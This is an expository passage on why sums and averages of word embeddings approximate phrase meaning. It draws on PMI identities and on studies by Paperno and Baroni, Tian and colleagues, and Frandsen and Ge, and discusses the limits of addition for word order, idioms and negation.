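A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything before it. For two words x₁ and x₂ followed by x₃, the logarithm of the probability splits exactly into

log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = log p(x₃) + PMI(x₃, x₂) + PMI(x₃, x₁ | x₂)

where the last term is the PMI of x₃ and x₁ among the cases in which x₂ stands between them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives the general version, with one term for each earlier token. If the last term equalled the ordinary PMI of x₃ and x₁, the evidence from the two words would simply add, as it does for word embeddings. The difference between the two is the dependence error σ − τ of Allen and Hospedales, except that word order now counts. SGNS never receives information about this difference,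 while next-token training rewards a model for learning it.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, ask which matrix a language model factorises. The model scores each candidate token by the inner product of the token's vector with a vector for the whole context. They assume that training can choose the context vectors freely and continues indefinitely, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Most tokens never follow a given context in the training text, so their scores for that context fall without limit. The directions of the vectors then depend only on which tokens ever follow which contexts. If a share r of the vocabulary follows a context, the matrix that approximates this limit has the entry 1 − r for those tokens and −r for all others.

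This matrix records whether a token follows a context but not how often, so it is not a PMI matrix. Addition also no longer represents "and", because combining two yes-or-no entries should give "yes" only if both are "yes", while adding them gives 2, 1 or 0, and no constant correction turns these into 1, 0 and 0. The link between training and matrix factorisation does carry over from word2vec. In a small transformer, Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw broad distinctions, such as that between animals and plants, appear before finer ones, and they found interpretable groups of words in GPT-2. Practical models have fewer dimensions than tokens, a case their theory leaves open.

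Logarithms of probabilities also appear when hidden concepts are analyzed instead of individual tokens. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts determine the next token. It derives that a token's score is an average of log p(concept | context), plus a term that depends only on the token, a term that depends only on the context, and a remainder. The remainder vanishes if the context and the next token together determine the concept. If two words give independent evidence about a concept, their contributions to the score would then add.

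Trained sequence models can support balanced differences. In the 2026 paper *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, models trained on short sequences of digits solved 99.2% of analogies such as 217 − 310 + 350 = 257, where each digit position acts as an attribute. Yang and colleagues are more cautious about networks in general. In their solvable model with two attributes, the steps that change one attribute become exactly parallel only if the interaction between the attributes is absent from either the inputs or the training targets. An image network they trained levelled off well short of exactly parallel steps. In next-token prediction, the targets contain an interaction wherever the conditional PMI of two words differs from their ordinary PMI, so exact additivity would be surprising.

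## Phrases whose words interact

Adding PMI values works when each word contributes independent evidence about the context. Words in the same phrase are the least likely to do this, because speakers choose them together.

### Paraphrase words and phrase vectors

Researchers compare sums of word vectors either with the vector of a single word that has the combined meaning, such as "king" for "royal" and "man", or with the vector of a phrase such as "card game". A program learns the phrase's vector by treating every occurrence of the phrase as one token. Mikolov and colleagues mixed the two kinds of comparison in their examples, which include the word "koruna" and the merged phrase "Volga River". Naito and colleagues tested the two kinds separately and found that centring helped with both.

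In the identity of Allen and Hospedales, the paraphrase error measures how much the contexts of a word such as "king" differ from those of the pair "royal" and "man". If we replace "king" with the phrase "royal man" itself, the phrase's induced distribution is by definition that of the pair, so the paraphrase error is zero and only the dependence error remains. This requires counting the pair as observed only where the two words form the phrase, which excludes "a man with a royal title".

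Phrase vectors are hard to learn directly because most phrases are rare. Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, counted words in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words. About 16,000 words occurred more than 200 times. These words can form some 256 million pairs, but only about 46,000 pairs of adjacent words occurred that often. For the other pairs, one has to compute the phrase vector from the word vectors.

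### How far phrases fall short of the sum

Paperno and Baroni (2016), in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, derive the identity for a phrase ab:

PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + PMI(ab | c) − PMI(ab)

Here PMI(ab) is log [ p(ab) / (p(a) p(b)) ], which measures how strongly the two words tend to form the phrase in the corpus as a whole. PMI(ab | c) measures the same tendency near the context word c. These are the terms τ and σ_c of Allen and Hospedales, applied to phrases. Their difference is zero if the context does not affect how readily the words combine, however strongly they tend to combine in general.

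To measure this correction, Paperno and Baroni took adjective–noun phrases that occur at least 1,000 times in 2.8 billion words of text, and counted how often each appeared in the same sentence as each of 872 common nouns. They report results for about 4,700 phrases, using only the context nouns with which a phrase has a positive PMI. The average PMI was 0.55 for the adjective and 0.63 for the noun, which add up to 1.18, but the average for the phrase was 0.80. The sum was too high for over 70% of the individual values and, after averaging over contexts, for over 92% of the phrases. Selecting positive values favours high values for the phrase, so it should, if anything, understate the shortfall.

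They give two reasons for it. The first is a shared topic. "Logical" and "operator" are both frequent near "calculus" because both belong to mathematical logic. If the topic makes the adjective, the noun and the phrase each k times as likely, all three have a PMI of log k, but the sum of the two words' PMIs is 2 log k. The second is that the words disambiguate each other. An operator can be someone who runs a machine, and "logical" can mean sensible, so either word could occur near "automobile", but the phrase "logical operator" hardly ever does.

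Paperno and Baroni also tried to predict the PMI vectors of phrases from those of their words, with negative values set to zero. Plain addition had a mean squared error of 0.71. Subtracting the average error, learned from other phrases, reduced this to 0.48. A weighted sum with one weight for adjectives and one for nouns did best, at 0.32, compared with 0.45 for a method that learns a whole matrix for each adjective.

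This is good evidence that plain sums are too long, but weaker evidence that they point in the wrong direction. Shrinking both word vectors by the same factor can greatly reduce the squared error without changing any cosine.

### A bound on the error of averaging

Tian and colleagues study the average of two word vectors, which is half their sum, and prove a limit on its distance from the phrase vector. Their argument starts from the overlap between contexts. In a sentence about "your tax rate", nearly the same words surround "tax", "rate" and "tax rate". Let π_t be the share of the occurrences of word t that are not next to word s. Then

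p(c | t) = π_t p(c | t without s) + (1 − π_t) p(c | st)

This has the same form as the "or" formula, because t covers its uses inside the phrase and its uses outside it. Its vector is therefore approximately a weighted average of a vector for each. The same is true of s. When we average the vectors of s and t, both contain the phrase vector, while the parts from their separate uses are unrelated and partly cancel. If all these vectors have length 1, the distance between the average and the phrase vector is at most

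√[ ½ (π_s² + π_t² + π_s π_t) ]

The bound is 0 if the words never occur apart, 0.61 if half of each word's occurrences are in the phrase, and 1.16 if only 5% are. Its maximum is 1.22, which is also the distance if the phrase vector and the two word vectors are all at right angles, so the theorem guarantees very little for most ordinary phrases.

The proof describes an infinitely large corpus and makes several assumptions about it:

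- Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.
- The ratio p(c | t) / p(c) exceeds a large number x with a probability proportional to 1/x.
- The ratios for different context words vary independently.
- The separate uses of s and t have unrelated contexts, but each is positively correlated with the contexts of the phrase.

With such a distribution of ratios, the average squared ratio is infinite, so a few extreme entries could determine the length of a vector built from raw probabilities. Taking logarithms prevents this. On Wikipedia, the lengths of phrase vectors had a standard deviation of about 0.1 with logarithms and over 0.5 without them.

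The logarithm has a different role here than in the PMI explanation. Tian and colleagues add 1/n, where n is the vocabulary size, to every probability before taking the logarithm. The rare context words that dominate their vectors have probabilities far below 1/n, where log(p + 1/n) is almost linear in p, so averaging the vectors amounts to averaging the probabilities. The theorem therefore supports addition as a way of mixing contexts rather than multiplying evidence.

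The assumptions held roughly in the British National Corpus. The correlations between context words were mostly weak, at 0.1 to 0.2. The average distribution of the ratios had the predicted shape, but only 16% of the context words passed a statistical test for it. The errors for about 45,000 phrases stayed within the bound with logarithms but not with raw probabilities. After compression to 200 dimensions, the errors still largely stayed within the bound for vectors from a least-squares factorisation, but not for SGNS and GloVe vectors.

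Tian and colleagues also compared the vectors with human judgements. People had rated how similar pairs of phrases are, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity". The table gives the correlation between these ratings and the cosines of the averaged vectors:

| Vectors | Verb–object | Compound noun | Adjective–noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, raw probabilities | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Factorised, logarithms | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
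| SGNS | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Disagreement among the raters limits the best possible score to about 0.7. Taking logarithms clearly helps, as the theory predicts. But SGNS did best on adjective–noun phrases even though its vectors violate the bound, so vectors can give good results without satisfying it. A small average error doesn't guarantee good scores, because raw probabilities gave the smallest average error on observed phrases but the lowest scores among the factorised vectors.

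### Why collocation helps an average but not a sum

According to this theorem, words that occur almost exclusively together are the easiest to combine. In Allen and Hospedales's account, however, dependence between the words is a source of error. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the average of the word vectors, while Allen and Hospedales's result concerns their sum.

Suppose that "Hong" and "Kong" occur only in "Hong Kong", that each makes up one word in 10,000, and that the phrase is ten times as frequent as usual near "harbour". Each word and the phrase then have a PMI of log 10, or 2.3, with "harbour". The dependence term σ is log 1,000, or 6.9, and τ is log 10,000, or 9.2, which gives a dependence error of −2.3. Adding the two words' PMIs gives 4.6, twice the phrase's PMI, while averaging them gives the correct value of 2.3. For independent words, such as "royal"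 and "man" in the running example, the sum is correct and the average is half the correct value.

| Case | First word | Second word | Average | Sum | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hong Kong" near "harbour" | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| "royal man" near "duke" | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean in Paperno and Baroni's data | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Real adjective–noun phrases lie between the two extremes. In both invented cases, the sum and the average point in the same direction as the phrase vector, so a cosine search with either would find it. Even strong dependence between the words preserves this direction if the second word only repeats the evidence of the first. The direction becomes less accurate when the dependence varies in a way that the two words' own PMI values do not reflect, as when "logical" and "operator" exclude each other's other senses near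 "automobile".

The benefit of collocation also depends on how the program counts words. If it merges phrases before training, as Mikolov and colleagues did, "Volga River" no longer counts as an occurrence of "Volga" or "river". The vectors for those words then come only from their uses outside the phrase, which removes the overlap that Tian and colleagues' proof relies on.

### A correction term for each pair

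Frandsen and Ge add a correction to the sum itself. They extend the random-walk model of Arora and colleagues so that the discourse vector h sometimes produces a syntactic pair, such as a noun and its adjective. The process first writes the noun a as usual. It then writes the adjective b with a probability proportional to

exp( v_b · h + T(v_a, v_b, h) )

where T is an array of d × d × d numbers and T(x, y, z) = Σ T_ijk x_i y_j z_k. The term T(v_a, v_b, h) makes some adjectives more or less likely with a particular noun, depending on the topic. For a given pair, it is an inner product of h with a vector, written T(v_a, v_b, ·). If the normalising sums are nearly constant, the most probable discourse vector therefore points in the direction of

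v_a + v_b + T(v_a, v_b, ·)

Frandsen and Ge estimate this array, which all pairs with the same syntactic relation share, from their PMI for three words. It amounts to

PMI3(a, b, w) = PMI([a, b], w) − PMI(a, w) − PMI(b, w)

where [a, b] means that a and b form a syntactic pair. This is the correction that Paperno and Baroni measured. Frandsen and Ge prove that in their model it is approximately T(v_a, v_b, v_w) / d. The model thus assumes that one function of the word vectors can predict how any adjective and noun interact.

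In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correction often made the nearest words more specific. For "complex numbers", the plain sum was close to "number", "function" and "integers", while the corrected vector was close to "eigenvalues", "hermitian" and "quaternions". For "took place", the nearest words changed from "place", "took" and "death" to "occurred", "scheduled" and "commenced". But the corrected vector for "complex numbers" was also close to "marginalia". Frandsen and Ge suspect that such errors arise because co-occurrences of three words are sparse.

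They then tested the vectors on human ratings of phrase similarity. With the correction at full strength, as the model prescribes, the results were worse than those of plain addition. They therefore multiplied it by a weight chosen on the ratings of other people, usually between 0.2 and 0.4 for adjective–noun phrases. The table gives the rank correlations for these phrases, including sums with the SIF weights described earlier:

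| Word vectors | Plain sum | Sum + weighted T | SIF sum | SIF sum + weighted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk model | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| GloVe | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.429 | 0.433 |
| CBOW | 0.471 | 0.474 | 0.489 | 0.492 |

The gain over plain addition is at most 0.014, and at most 0.013 for verb–object phrases. On adjective–noun phrases, giving less weight to common words helped more, although this ignores interaction. The small gains show that it is hard to improve on plain addition with counts of three words. Interaction may still be important, because the estimate of T is noisy and the test compares phrases only with each other.

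### Word order, idioms and negation

A sum ignores word order, so phrases or whole sentences made of the same words get the same vector even when their meanings differ. Tian and colleagues cite Landauer's example of two such sentences. In one, an office worker has a drinking problem. In the other, an office manager who has been drinking hits a sales worker with a bottle.

Tian and colleagues account for word order by giving each word two vectors, one for its use as the left word of a phrase and one for its use as the right word. They label context words as near or far and leave a gap where the other word of the phrase would be, so that the labels for the two words match only if the words are in the right order. With these vectors, "pose problem" was close to "arise dilemma", and "problem pose" was close to "difficulty cause". Addition can therefore represent the order of two words if the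 vectors already encode their positions.

Idioms are a harder problem because, in a sum, a word makes the same contribution to every phrase. The difference between the vectors of "white wine" and "wine" would have to equal the difference between those of "white lie" and "lie". But "white" describes a colour in one phrase and means "harmless" in the other, and a single vector cannot represent both changes. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not distinguish "white lie" from an ordinary phrase such as "high price". The bound can even be small for an idiom, so an accurate sum does not prove that a phrase gets its meaning from its parts. For example, "hocus" and "pocus" rarely occur apart, so their vectors, and therefore their average, are close to the vector of the whole phrase, although neither word has a meaning of its own to contribute.

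The same caution applies to newer models. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested addition on 8,956 English compounds, including opaque ones such as "dumbbell". The sum of the two parts' vectors had an average cosine of 0.85 with the compound's vector in embedding models from Google and Mistral, and 0.61 in one from OpenAI. But invented compounds such as "zoodough" scored as high as real ones in the Mistral model. Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture. A simpler possible explanation is that the models pick up the spelling of both parts within the compound, which would make the vectors similar whether or not the meaning is compositional.

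Adding a fixed vector cannot represent negation. Suppose that adding a vector n for "not" turned "happy" into "sad" and "sad" into "happy". Then adding n twice to "happy" would give "happy" again, so n would have to be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. The "not" formula of Naito and colleagues avoids this by multiplying a word's position relative to the centre of a category by a negative number, which reverses it. Someone has to choose the category first.

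The word "not" occurs in almost every kind of text, so its centred vector should be short, and adding it to "happy" should change little. Tian and colleagues take the closeness of their vector for "not enough" to "always want" as a sign that addition captures meaning beyond single words. But the first phrase on their list of neighbours for "not enough" is "really sufficient", which means nearly the opposite.
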